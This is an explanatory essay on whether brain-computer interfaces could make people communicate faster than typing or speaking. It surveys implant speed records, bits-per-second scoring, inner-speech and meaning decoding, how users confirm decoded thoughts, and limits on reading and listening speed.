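But a link could help with sketching instead of replacing it. If it could put a rough version of the architect's idea on a screen straight away, she could look at it, notice the courtyard and change the plan in less time than she now needs for the first sketch. She might go through 50 designs in an afternoon. Of all the everyday uses of a brain link, this has the best chance of speeding up thought itself, because each picture would give her something new to think about. That would only work if a device could read a picture from her brain well enough to be worth looking at.

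### What takes the time when AI does the drawing and the coding?

Image generators already turn a sentence into a finished picture in seconds, without any implant. People who use them still have to decide what they want, look at the results, and work out what is wrong with them, which hints at how they would spend their time with a brain link.

Suppose an illustrator used to spend ten hours on a book cover, one on the idea and nine on painting it. A perfect link, by eliminating the painting time, would have made her ten times as fast. With an image generator, she still spends an hour on the idea, then another hour on 40 versions, each of which takes 15 seconds to describe, 15 seconds to generate and a minute to judge. The generator has cut the total from ten hours to two. A link that removed only the time she spends typing descriptions would now save ten minutes and make her 1.09 times as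 fast.

A link could save more time if it conveyed what she meant precisely enough that she needed fewer versions. With 5 versions instead of 40, and no descriptions to type, the cover would take about 66 minutes, and she would be 1.8 times as fast as with the generator alone. Most of the benefit would come from conveying her meaning more precisely, and she can get some of it by giving the generator a rough sketch along with her description. These numbers are made up. An illustrator with an exact picture in her head would gain the most from a link, because without one she might need hundreds of versions and still not get that picture.

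In February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a way of making software that he called "vibe coding". He talked to an AI coding assistant through a dictation app and hardly touched the keyboard. A few spoken sentences could produce hundreds of lines of code. The assistant saved much more typing by writing the code than dictation saved by replacing the keyboard.

For example, a programmer's 60-word request to an AI takes 72 seconds to type at 50 words a minute and 24 seconds to say at 150. If the AI then works for ten minutes and she spends five checking the result, dictation shortens the whole cycle from 16.2 minutes to 15.4, making her about 5% faster. Dictation may help more if, as Musk might predict, speaking encourages her to explain what she wants in more detail and the AI makes fewer mistakes as a result.

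Neither change is a clean test, because the AI tools were improving while people were learning to use them. But Karpathy's account shows that one way to go much faster is to stop reading the changes the assistant makes to the code. He said he had done this, and thought it was fine for throwaway weekend projects. Programmers whose code has to work still need to check it, no matter how quickly they can ask for it.

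## How fast are the brain implants that exist now?

To speed up someone who can already talk and type, a brain link would have to be faster than her voice and hands. The fastest speech implants now produce about 75 words a minute, half the pace of ordinary conversation, and the best cursor implants roughly match a computer mouse. The people who use these implants are paralysed or have lost their speech, and one of them could otherwise communicate at only about 6 words a minute.

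### How an output implant works

Most output implants record from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands to the muscles. A person whose muscles no longer respond may still produce those commands. When the person tries to move a hand to the right, some neurons in the motor cortex fire faster and others fire more slowly. Surgeons usually place the electrodes in the hand area for controlling a cursor and in the speech area for talking, but the man in the study by Card and colleagues does both with electrodes in his speech area.

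The decoder has to learn from examples what each pattern of firing means. Nobody can see what a paralysed person is trying to do, so researchers tell him what to try. In *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2017), two participants watched a cursor move by itself while they tried to move along with it. The decoder learned which patterns went with which movements, and the researchers then retrained it while the participants steered the cursor themselves. Researchers train a speech decoder by having the person try to say sentences that appear on a screen.

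Bliss Chapman, who worked on Neuralink's decoder, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the main difficulty is still knowing what the user is trying to do from one millisecond to the next. A user's way of controlling the cursor can also change. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, first moved the cursor by imagining hand movements. One day he found that he could move it just by intending it to move.

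In speech implants, a language model corrects many of the decoder's mistakes. If the decoder's output could mean that a word began with either "b" or "p", the model will select "I'm going to have a bath" over "I'm going to have a path". When the man in Card's study stops speaking, the system rechecks the whole sentence, which typically takes 1.8 seconds. The remaining mistakes can be hard for a listener to spot because the sentence is often still good English. One sentence that the man rated only "mostly correct" came out as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales".

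### Scoring a cursor in bits per second

Researchers usually test cursor control on a grid of squares. One square lights up, the user moves the cursor there and selects it, and another lights up. The score is

B = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / time in seconds

N is the number of squares. The formula uses N − 1 because one key on a real keyboard would be for deleting, and it subtracts wrong selections because each would take an extra selection to undo. If someone using a grid of 36 squares makes 50 correct selections and 5 wrong ones in a minute, the net is 45 selections. Each counts as log₂ 35, or 5.13 bits, so the score is 5.13 × 45 / 60, or about 3.8 bits per second.

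That is close to the 3.7 bits per second that the best of Pandarinath's three participants averaged. The other two averaged 2.2 and 1.4, but each had more than doubled their score from an earlier study. Before that, Baranauskas (2014), in *What limits the performance of current invasive brain machine interfaces?*, had found little improvement over about ten years of experiments with implants, apart from two unusually good results. He used the example of a wheelchair to show why a few bits per second matter. An EEG cap that transmits 0.25 to 0.5 bits per second needs 2 to 4 seconds to send the one-bit command to stop, and by then even a slow wheelchair has rolled another metre or two.

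Neuralink's scores are much higher. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that Arbaugh reached 4.6 bits per second in his first research session and later 8.0, even though some of the threads that carry the electrodes had pulled out of his brain. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* gives his record as 9.51 in July 2024, when only about 15% of his electrodes were working. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that by January 2026 several other participants had scored above 8 to 10, and that one, Nick, had passed 10 in his first week.

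### Is that as fast as a mouse?

On Neuralink's own game, the implant is about as fast as a typical able-bodied person using a mouse. The company's engineers scored about 10 bits per second with a mouse, and Tesla North gives 8 to 10 as the usual range for able-bodied people. But Chapman has scored 17.1 with a mouse. His grid had 35 rows and 35 columns, so each correct click counted as log₂ 1,224, or 10.3 bits, and he made about 100 a minute. Arbaugh's record with the implant works out at 56 to 58 net clicks a minute, depending on whether he used that grid or the 30-by-30 one that Neuralink offers to the public.

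Standard tests of computer mice give lower numbers. Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026), in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, tested 48 able-bodied students, who averaged 5.17 bits per second with an ordinary mouse when the targets were arranged in a circle. With a headband that picks up mainly muscle and eye signals from the forehead, they averaged 0.43. The scoring methods differ, so these results don't show that Neuralink's best users are twice as fast as people with a mouse.

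Pino and colleagues based their score on Fitts's law, which uses a target's distance relative to its width. On Neuralink's 35-by-35 grid, the next target is about 18 squares away on average, so a click would count as about 4 bits by this method instead of 10.3. The grid formula gives a higher figure because it counts the choice of both a row and a column. Converted roughly this way, Arbaugh's record is just under 4 bits per second and Chapman's is about 7, with the students' scores in between.

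Even with the same formula, the size of the grid affects the result. Using the implant, Card's participant scored 2.90 bits per second on a 14-by-14 grid but 1.67 on a 6-by-6 grid with larger squares. By the formula, these scores correspond to about 23 and 20 net selections a minute, so most of the difference comes from the number of squares. With an eye tracker, he scored 0.80 on the 14-by-14 grid and 2.59 on the 6-by-6 grid, so the implant was much better than the tracker for small targets but worse for large ones.

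A grid score can also overstate how fast someone communicates. The participant who averaged 3.7 bits per second in Pandarinath and colleagues' study typed about 39 correct characters a minute by pointing at letters. At one bit per character, that is only 0.65 bits per second. Many of his selections carried little information because the letters in English text are so predictable.

The grid requires hardly any thought, either, since the lit square shows the player what to choose. One of Pandarinath's participants, a 51-year-old woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), typed 31.6 correct characters a minute when copying sentences. When she answered questions in her own words on the same keyboard layout, she typed 24.4. The researchers attributed the difference to the mental work of composing, although they had also asked her to keep her hands still while she composed, which may have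 slowed her. If they are right, thinking already took up a noticeable share of her time at about 5 words a minute.

### From handwriting to speech

Pointing at one letter after another is slow, so researchers turned to movements people already use for language. In 2021, an implant that decoded attempted handwriting reached 90 characters, or about 18 words, a minute. More recently, two people typed by trying to move their fingers as if on an ordinary keyboard. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that the faster of them reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6% of the words wrong. The decoder needed as few as 30 practice sentences, according to *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026). Tesla North reports 40 words a minute for Neuralink participants who type with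 imagined finger movements.

Speech is faster than handwriting but harder to decode. The first decoder to work in someone with speech paralysis came in 2021 and had a vocabulary of only 50 words, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*. Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* describes how researchers at Stanford decoded a woman's attempted speech at that speed in 2023. Her system had a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The same year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) decoded a woman's speech at 78 words a minute and had an on-screen avatar speak her words aloud. Both systems got about one word in four wrong.

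The next big gain was in accuracy. According to *A Lost Voice Regained*, the team at the University of California, Davis (UC Davis) reported in 2024 that the man Card and colleagues later studied could copy sentences at 31.6 words a minute with 97.5% of the words right. In 2025 the team switched to a better decoder, and accuracy in the copying test rose to 99.2%.

| Who and how | Words a minute | Words wrong |
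|---|---|---|
| Stanford, attempted speech, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% |
| UCSF, attempted speech, 2023 | 78 | about 25% |
| UC Davis, attempted speech, 2024 | 31.6 | 2.5% |
| UC Davis, mouthing words without making a sound, published 2026 | 49.7 | 3.5% |
| Attempted typing, 2026 | 22 | 1.6% |
| Neuralink, attempted speech, October 2026 | 75 | 5.8% |

Small differences in the error rate matter a lot over a whole sentence. If each word had the same independent chance of being wrong, the Stanford system would get a ten-word sentence completely right only 7% of the time. The figure would be 55% with Neuralink's error rate and 92% with 99.2% accuracy. Real errors tend to cluster, so the actual percentages would be higher, but the 2023 systems would still have been frustrating to use.

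Everyday conversation is also harder than copying. The man in Card's study used his implant at home for 19 months and produced 183,060 sentences, averaging nearly 11 words. The system got 53% of them exactly right, he corrected another 13%, and he rated 26% as mostly correct, which leaves about 8% wrong. He often ran several sentences together, tiredness affected his accuracy, and he had the best decoder only for the last few months.

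His 1.96 million words would take about 580 hours to say at his average of 56 words a minute. He had the system running for 3,800 hours, so he was talking for roughly 15% of that time, even though he had waited years for a fast way to speak. The rest of the time, he did other things, such as using his computer, or left the system idle.

Researchers are also trying to turn brain signals into a voice without producing text first. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that the UC Davis team's system does this with a delay of 10 milliseconds. When the team reanalysed its recordings with an improved method, listeners could understand 94% of the words, though experts told the newspaper that the method still needs testing in real time. A trained singer who had lost her voice to ALS also sang a scale. A short delay and a controllable pitch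 may matter more in conversation than a few extra words a minute, since they let people interrupt or make a joke.

### Neuralink's 75 words a minute

Neuralink announced the first results of its VOICE speech trial on 28 October 2026. In the first week of use, one participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and about one word in 17 wrong. That is about 6 bits per second, assuming one bit per character. ifeng's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that the company plans to enrol about six people. The trial mainly tests whether the device and the surgery are safe over 12 months, and speech performance is a secondary measure.

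The result is impressive for a first week, but Neuralink released it through a social media post and a conference talk without a full paper. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, points out that the company hasn't said whether 75 words a minute was an average or a peak, or whether the participant was reading sentences chosen in advance. Both make a large difference to the measured speed. UC Davis's 56 words a minute is an average over more than a year and a half of the man's own conversation, so the two figures can't be compared directly if Neuralink measured the best minutes of a copying test.

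Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute, close to the ordinary speaking pace of 150. Reaching it would restore something close to normal conversation to people who can't speak, and would let other people communicate silently at about the speed they already talk.

### Two hundred bits per second from a sheep

Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a much higher rate for the company's implant, more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, or more than 100 with a delay of 11. The company describes this as over 20 times the first reported performance of Neuralink's implant.

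Researchers played sequences of tones to sheep while the implant recorded from the auditory cortex, the area that processes sound. Software then predicted which tones had been played, and the researchers calculated how much information the predictions contained about the real sequence. In a demonstration, they encoded each letter as a series of five tones, played a passage of text to the sheep, and decoded it from the implant's recordings at the pace of a skilled reader. Using five tones per letter made transmission slower than the device's maximum rate but almost free of errors.

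A computer chose the tones and the sheep only heard them, so the 200 bits per second measure how well the device can read a signal that came into the brain from outside. Arbaugh's rate also depends on how well he could see each target and steer the cursor to it. Dividing one rate by the other therefore doesn't tell us how much faster a person could communicate with Paradromics' device.

It is still a useful engineering test. A company can use it to compare designs before operating on anyone, and it suggests that the hardware won't limit a person whose speech carries 13 or even 39 bits per second.

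Paradromics announced in September 2026 that the first participant in its clinical study had used the implant to answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. She is a Michigan woman in her sixties with motor neuron disease, and her first freely chosen sentence was "Okay, I have a lot to say." We will learn much more about a brain link from her speed in long, unscripted conversations than we can from the sheep.

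### Why a slow message needs many electrodes

Angle, who runs Paradromics, argues that recording from a thousand electrodes can be worthwhile even if people communicate at only about 10 bits per second. Angle gives the example of a police speed camera. Sending a seven-character number plate to the billing department takes 56 bits, at 8 bits per character, but a camera with 56 pixels couldn't read the plate.

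Individual neurons are unreliable, so a decoder has to combine many of them. Suppose each neuron's firing correctly indicates whether someone is trying to move left or right 60% of the time. A decoder that took a majority vote among 101 neurons whose errors were unrelated would be right about 98% of the time, but all 101 together would still convey only one bit. In practice, neighbouring neurons often make the same errors, so a decoder may need more neurons or electrodes that are further apart.

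More electrodes also let a person use more kinds of movement. Neuralink's decoder had trouble telling Arbaugh's left ring finger from his left middle finger because his electrodes happened to pick up too few neurons that distinguished them. More electrodes also reduce the effect of day-to-day drift in neurons' background activity, because the decoder depends less on each electrode. But Chapman says control improves only with the logarithm of the number of electrodes. Each doubling would then bring the same gain, so going from a thousand electrodes to a million would improve control only ten times as much as going from a thousand to two thousand.

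A better language model can't fully replace missing recordings. In *AI is Not the Bottleneck in BCI*, Angle compares electrodes in the brain to microphones in the stands of a football stadium, which pick up individual voices. He compares electrodes on the brain's surface or in its blood vessels to microphones in the car park, which pick up only the roar of the crowd. He says that implants in blood vessels transmit less than 1 bit per second and allow 3 to 4 words a minute. Angle is describing his competitors, but the arithmetic supports his general point. English carries about 5 bits per word, so even with perfect prediction, 1 bit per second is enough for only 12 words a minute. A system that produced 150 words a minute at that rate would have to make up most of them.

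### Can any implant beat an able-bodied person?

| Task | Best implant results | Able-bodied people |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking squares in Neuralink's game | just over 10 bits per second | usually 8 to 10, record 17.1 |
| Typing | 40 words a minute | 51 on average in the Finnish study, 120 for an advanced typist |
| Speaking | 75 to 78 words a minute | about 150 |

Nick's score of over 10 puts him slightly ahead of most people using a mouse, at least in one game. Speech implants now produce words faster than the average person types. But no implant comes close to the speed at which an able-bodied person can dictate.

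The benefits for paralysed people are much larger because their alternatives are so slow. Before his implant, Card's participant could type 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse. A 100-word email that takes two minutes of thought would take him about 18 minutes with the mouse and just under 4 with the implant, at 56 words a minute, so the implant would make him 4.7 times as fast. A perfect link would leave only the two minutes of thought, making him another 1.9 times as fast. Someone who can dictate the same email at 150 words a minute already needs only 2 minutes 40 seconds, so a perfect link would make her 1.3 times as fast.

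Implants will probably get closer to the speed of natural speech, but decoding attempted speech may not take them far beyond it, because the brain sends commands to the lips, tongue and jaw at roughly the pace of talking. Card's participant sped up from about 30 words a minute to more than 50 when he stopped trying to use his voice and only mouthed the words, which he found less tiring. So part of the delay had come from his body, and he might go faster if he didn't have to move his face at all. To go much faster than people talk, an implant would probably have to pick up what someone means before the brain turns it into movements of the mouth.

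## Could an implant read a thought before it becomes words or movement?

In response to the evidence on typing and dictation, defenders of a brain link argue that it might send the thought itself, whereas keyboards, microphones and today's speech implants all transmit words. Researchers have decoded several kinds of brain activity that are closer to thought than attempted speech is, including silent words, the gist of stories and the contents of videos. This decoding is still slower or less accurate than the best attempted-speech implants, and almost all of it has been tested on thoughts the researchers chose in advance.

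### Words that people say silently

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) used electrodes in the motor cortex to record from four people with severe speech and movement problems. The participants tried to say seven short words, such as "kite" and "choice", and also imagined saying them, listened to them and read them. A word produced a similar pattern of activity in each task, but a weaker one when the person only imagined saying it. Software identified which of the seven words one woman was trying to say 98% of the time, and which she was imagining saying 73% of the time.

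Three of the four also imagined whole sentences while a decoder turned them into text. With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got 14% to 33% of the words wrong, depending on the person. Two of them tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates of 26% to 54%. The man in Card's study had the 14% result. When he tries to speak, his implant gets fewer than 3% of the words wrong in copying tests with the larger vocabulary.

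Imagining speech may still be faster for people with paralysis, because trying to speak is hard work. The same man compared the effort to being "stuck in quicksand". Frank Willett, who led the research, reported a speed of 146 words a minute in slides for the German Ethics Council, with 29% of the words wrong and a 50-word vocabulary (Willett 2025, *Implantable BCIs for Restoring Communication*). That is nearly twice Neuralink's 75 words a minute for attempted speech, but only about as fast as able-bodied people talk.

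Other brain areas may be better places than the motor cortex to look for silent words. *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* describes two people with electrodes in an area further back in the brain. They silently said eight words, two of them made up. A decoder identified the correct word 79% of the time for one person and 23% for the other, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Willett said in an interview (Goldman, 2025, *Study of promising speech-enabling interface offers hope for restoring communication*) that he also wants to try areas associated with language and hearing.

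Neuralink demonstrated imagined speech in March 2026 with Kenneth Shock, who has ALS. According to Particle News' *Neuralink shows brain implant turning thought into spoken words for ALS patient*, he trained the system by speaking sentences aloud, then mouthing them, then only imagining them. The system took a few seconds to respond and made mistakes. Myle's *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* reported that Neuralink had still not published accuracy figures by September. That same month, Neuralink showed another participant, Terry, using the implant to talk to his wife. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) describes this as speech "by thought alone", but also says that the signals appeared when Terry attempted to speak.

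With all of these systems, the user has to find the words before the decoder can detect them. Kunz and colleagues also tried to decode unscripted thoughts. When two people counted shapes on a screen, the decoder picked up numbers that tended to rise as the counting went on. When people were given prompts such as "think about your favorite quote from a movie", the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of its sentences were gibberish. It seems to work best when people deliberately recite something in their heads.

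All of this requires surgery. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) treats it as settled that inner speech can be decoded, but leaves open whether scalp electrodes can ever do it well enough to be useful.

### The gist of a story

Meaning is harder to decode than silent speech, but it is closer to what defenders of the link want. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as areas of the brain become more or less active. Each participant first spent about 16 hours in the scanner listening to stories, so that a model could learn how that person's brain responded to different meanings. The decoder then worked out a new story in steps:

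1. A language model produced several possible continuations of the text so far.
2. The model of the person's brain predicted the activity that each continuation would cause.
3. The decoder kept the continuations whose predictions best matched the scan, and started again.

In one passage, the speaker said she hadn't known whether to scream, cry or run away, and had told someone to leave her alone. The decoder's version had her screaming and crying, and a woman saying "I told you to leave me alone". It captured the mood and several events but confused who said what. In his notes on the research, the software designer Andy Matuschak gives a word error rate of 92 to 94%, which he considers misleading because the decoder is meant to capture the gist.

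The same method recovered some of the meaning of stories that people only imagined and of silent films that they watched. The films are better evidence for wordless thought because the participants had no words to hear or recite.

The scanner is slow, though. The story recordings in *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026) contain one image every two seconds. Blood flow also takes about ten seconds to rise and fall after a burst of brain activity. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute says 25 words in that time, so each image mixes the effects of many words. The participants also heard the test story ten times, which lets researchers average out noise. They couldn't do this with a passing thought that occurs only once.

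Newer systems are designed to work around this. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026) uses non-invasive recordings with much better timing than fMRI and decodes one summary of a sentence's meaning, without needing the timing of each word. But many different sentences fit the same summary. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) converts fMRI scans into the numbers that a multilingual language model uses to represent meaning, then searches for a sentence that fits them.

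### What someone is seeing or picturing

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) used brain scans to write descriptions of short videos that people watched. Software learned to convert their brain activity into the features a language model had computed from the videos' captions. To describe a new video, the software started with a rough text and repeatedly replaced words, keeping the changes that brought the text closer to the features decoded from the brain. The descriptions captured what people had watched, and the method also worked when people only recalled a video.

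The decoding still worked when Horikawa left out activity from the brain's main language areas. So the meaning of a scene, including who is doing what to whom, is present in brain activity outside the areas that handle words. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* also supports this. Decoders trained on both pictures and captions were better at decoding what people imagined than those trained on only one, and they used activity from areas spread widely over the cortex.

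This is good evidence that some thoughts exist in the brain without words, but the method is very slow. If a scanner could identify without error which of 1,000 videos someone had in mind, once every ten seconds, it would convey about 10 bits each time. That is 1 bit per second, less than a tenth of the rate of ordinary speech. Implants can record much faster than scanners, but no implant yet covers all the areas that the scans suggest are involved.

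### Is there a finished thought to send?

Jiang points out that mind reading and knowledge uploads would both require meaningful thoughts to already exist in a form a device could transmit. Sometimes they probably do. Someone who can't remember the word "colander" can picture one, explain what it is for, and reject "sieve" when a friend suggests it. She knows what she means and lacks only the word, so a link might help her.

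People form other thoughts only as they express them. Suppose she leaves a cinema feeling that the ending was wrong, and her friend asks why. She says it was too sudden, decides that isn't quite right, and settles on "the sister would never have forgiven him". Before her friend asked, a link could have sent only her dissatisfaction, because she hadn't yet worked out the reason. Kunz and colleagues similarly suggest that inner monologue may never become concrete enough to decode.

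In the decoding experiments, the participants' brains were handling content that somebody had already finished. A director had decided what happened in the videos, a storyteller had written the stories, and the researchers had chosen most of the silent sentences. The experiments therefore don't show how common each kind of thought is, and a decoder may find much less when a person is forming a new opinion.

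An unfinished thought could still be useful to an AI. If the implant detected that a reader disliked the ending of a story, the AI could offer her five possible reasons to choose from. That might well be quicker for her than finding the reason herself, but the AI would then be doing part of her thinking.

### Learning one person's code

People also differ in how their brains encode ideas. No neuron in one brain has an exact counterpart in another, and a dog means something different to a vet than to someone who was bitten as a child. In the fMRI story experiment, decoders trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance. Copying a pattern of activity from one brain to another therefore wouldn't copy the thought, which is a serious problem for Musk's hope that two people could exchange concepts directly.

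This is a much smaller problem for a link to an AI, because a decoder only has to learn one person's code. Speech implants already do this. Some evidence also suggests that a decoder could learn the code for meaning without being trained on every idea separately. Language models represent each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words used in similar ways get similar embeddings. *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* reports on three people with electrodes in a language area of the brain, who listened to a 30-minute podcast. Words with similar embeddings tended to produce similar brain activity. The researchers could therefore predict the activity for a word they had left out of the training data, using only how its embedding related to those of other words.

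The podcast experiment tested only words that people heard, in one area of the brain. If its result held for thoughts in general, a person could train the decoder on a few thousand ideas and then use it for new ones. But training on private thoughts is harder because someone has to label each one. Researchers can ask a participant to say "kite" and label the recording "kite". To label a wordless idea, the participant has to describe it, draw it or pick it out from a set of pictures. The decoder learns from those labels, so it may miss whatever the participant couldn't express, which is what the link is supposed to add.

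An experiment could test this fairly directly. An architect would plan a small house in her head, without talking or sketching, and a decoder trained on her earlier ideas would produce a drawing. She would see that drawing among nine others, which an AI had made from the same brief without brain data, and say which was closest to her plan. If the decoder had learned nothing, she would choose its drawing about one time in ten. If she chose it nine times in ten, and it appeared before she could have made a rough sketch, that would strongly support the defenders. The decoys matter because people can easily mistake a good drawing for the one they had in mind.

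### Which thoughts count as hers?

Even with a perfect decoder, the user must still decide which of the decoded thoughts to endorse, as Jiang points out. We can call this the confirmation problem. Before someone says her new job is "fine", the words "awful" and "tiring" may also have been active in her brain. She may feel a flash of envy at a colleague's news and be sincerely pleased a second later. A classifier might detect that she leans towards one candidate in an election before she has decided how to vote. We wouldn't say she had told anyone these things just because they happened in her brain.

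Jiang argues that brain activity becomes communication only when the person recognises it, approves it and can take responsibility for it. Law and ordinary conversation depend on this too. For example, a contract binds people to what they signed, whatever else they were thinking.

Users need time to approve what a decoder finds, and better recording can give them more to approve. If a decoder finds ten possible six-word remarks in one second of brain activity, a user reading 238 words a minute needs 15 seconds to read them all. Doubling the number of electrodes might let the decoder find twenty. It might also help the decoder guess which remark the user wants, and Jiang expects real gains from this at first because the user has fewer choices to make. But as the decoder picks up more imagined and suppressed language, Jiang expects the speed to depend more and more on how quickly the user can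 approve remarks.

People approve their words by speaking or typing them. In *Even Perfect Decoder-only BCIs will have less signal and precision*, Strasser argues that muscles have a built-in way to submit a command, such as pressing a key, that an idle thought can't trigger. A brain link would need a deliberate mental switch, which takes effort to use. Strasser labels the argument speculative, but it fits what Kunz and colleagues found. Trying to speak produced a signal that was missing when people only imagined speaking, and this signal was at least about as large as the differences between words. A decoder can use it to ignore private thoughts, but a link that read thoughts before any attempt to speak would lose it.

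Kunz and colleagues tried a password instead. The system did not decode a woman's inner speech until she imagined a particular phrase, which it detected with 98.75% accuracy. Willett suggests an unusual phrase such as "as above, so below". A password should prevent most accidental leaks, but a person who unlocks the decoder hasn't approved everything it then outputs.

The man in the study by Card and colleagues already checks and corrects his own sentences, and he can turn on a privacy mode that stops the researchers from recording. Checking is easier for him than it would be with a thought-reading link, because he knows exactly which sentence he tried to say and can quickly see whether the screen matches it.

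### Eight drafts and three bits

An AI could reduce the checking by offering a few finished texts instead of a stream of fragments. Suppose a tenant needs to send her landlord a 500-word letter about a broken boiler, and an AI writes eight drafts. If they are equally likely to suit her, picking one takes log₂ 8, or 3 bits. At 5 bits per word, the letter contains about 2,500 bits. The AI supplied nearly all of them, using its training and any information it had about her. Typing a 30-word request first would add about 150 bits to her share.

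The students who used a normal keyboard in the essay experiment wrote about 12 words a minute, including thinking time. The table is based on the assumption that she writes at the same speed, reads 238 words a minute, and spends 10 seconds on each change.

| How she gets the letter | Her time | Bits she supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Writes it herself | 42 minutes | about 2,500 |
| Reads all eight drafts and picks one | 17 minutes | 3 |
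| Reads a 15-word summary of each, picks one and reads that draft | under 3 minutes | 3 |
| Does the same, then changes 20 words | about 6 minutes | about 280 |

With the summaries, she finishes about 16 times as fast as she would by writing the letter. That is a far bigger speedup than anyone has got from a faster keyboard or dictation. But she doesn't need an implant, because pressing a key to choose a draft takes less than a second.

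The risk is that she sends what the AI predicted instead of what she meant. Three bits only let her choose among eight letters. If she had written her own, she might have realised halfway through that she would put up with the boiler until spring in return for lower rent. If none of the drafts includes that offer, she can't choose it, and she may never think of it. The letter she sends passes Jiang's test because she has read and approved it, even though it isn't the one she would have written.

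Each edit she makes to the 500-word draft supplies about 14 bits of information, about 9 from choosing which word to change and roughly 5 from the new word. Twenty edits therefore supply about 280 bits, almost a hundred times as much as picking a draft did, and take her about 3 extra minutes.

The same thing can happen inside a decoder, where it is harder to notice. *Brain-CLIPLM* describes a system that recovers a few important words from EEG, then has a language model build a sentence around them. If the words were "doctor", "Tuesday" and "afraid", the sentence might be "I'm afraid of seeing the doctor on Tuesday" or "The doctor is afraid he can't see you on Tuesday". Both are good English, and the brain recording doesn't determine which is right. Strasser guesses that half an hour of brain recording would yield only 100 to 1,000 useful bits about what a person wants, out of the 18,000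 that Zheng and Meister's rate would allow. An AI would have to fill in the rest from what people generally want.

More bandwidth could be valuable here even if it didn't make anyone express themselves faster, because the AI has less to make up when a decoder recovers more from the person. An implant might also detect which sentence of the draft made the tenant hesitate, and the AI could offer to rewrite it. She would still have to work out whether the sentence was wrong or just uncomfortable to read.

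## Could an implant put information into the brain faster than the eyes and ears?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that sending more data into the brain would hardly help people think or learn faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that make sense of it. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is very good at extracting meaning from them. The parts that would need upgrading include almost the whole brain, so Bostrom reasoned that the upgrade would amount to a human-level AI, which could just as well run on a computer outside the skull. He also thought that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant by using a computer with their eyes and hands, without risking infection or bleeding in the brain.

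In the 2014 online discussion of the book, one reader asked why making sense of the data should be such a bottleneck. The reader added that even if it is, data in a different form might be easier to understand.

The form information takes affects how easily people understand it. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small sets of numbers with almost the same averages, spreads and correlations. The sets are hard to tell apart in a table, but anyone who sees them plotted notices at once that one follows a curve and another a straight line with one stray point. The graphs contain no more information than the table. But people can already see graphs, so to do better, an implant would need a form of data that is even easier to understand and that the eyes and ears can't receive.

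### How fast can people read and listen?

Reading and listening seem to have similar speed limits, which we wouldn't expect if the eyes and ears were holding people back. In 1982 the psychologist Ronald Carver gave college students passages at controlled speeds, some as text and some as speeded-up recordings. They understood the most per minute at about 300 words a minute, whether they were reading or listening. Above that speed, they understood less per minute even though they were getting more words. At 5 bits per word, 300 words a minute is 25 bits per second, or 1/400,000 of what the eye can send.

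Emerson Foulke and Thomas Sticht found a similar limit in their 1969 review of research on speeded speech. Comprehension fell slowly up to about 275 words a minute and much faster above that. Listeners could still recognise individual words at speeds where they could no longer follow a whole passage, so their ears were evidently still picking up the words.

A 1980 experiment comes closer to testing a brain link because it removed the need for eye movements. Mary Potter and colleagues showed people paragraphs one word at a time, always in the same place. People can read a single sentence this way at 12 words a second, or 720 words a minute, but participants remembered much less of a paragraph at that speed than at 4 words a second. Marcel Just and colleagues found a similar problem in trained speed readers. At about 700 words a minute, the speed readers understood less than ordinary readers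 did, and little more than untrained people who were skimming.

Most people could still take in words somewhat faster than they do. Dillon Murphy and colleagues (2022) had students watch lecture videos at different speeds and then answer 40 questions. The students averaged 26 correct answers at normal speed, 25 at double speed and 22 at two and a half times normal speed. If the lecturers spoke at 150 words a minute, double speed was 300, the same as Carver's best rate.

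Practice can raise the limit on taking in words further, even with ordinary hearing. Some blind people who use screen readers can understand synthetic speech at up to 22 syllables a second, which is nearly 900 words a minute in English. Researchers usually test this by having them repeat sentences, so the results may not show how well they could follow a difficult argument at that speed.

All these experiments used words, so they don't rule out that some other form of input would be faster. To find out, researchers would have to put information into the brain in that form, but implants can so far deliver only simple sensations.

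### Sounds and touches

The cochlear implant is by far the most successful device for sending information into the nervous system, and about a million people have received one. It turns sound into pulses on up to 22 electrodes in the inner ear, which stimulate the auditory nerve. Many users can talk on the phone.

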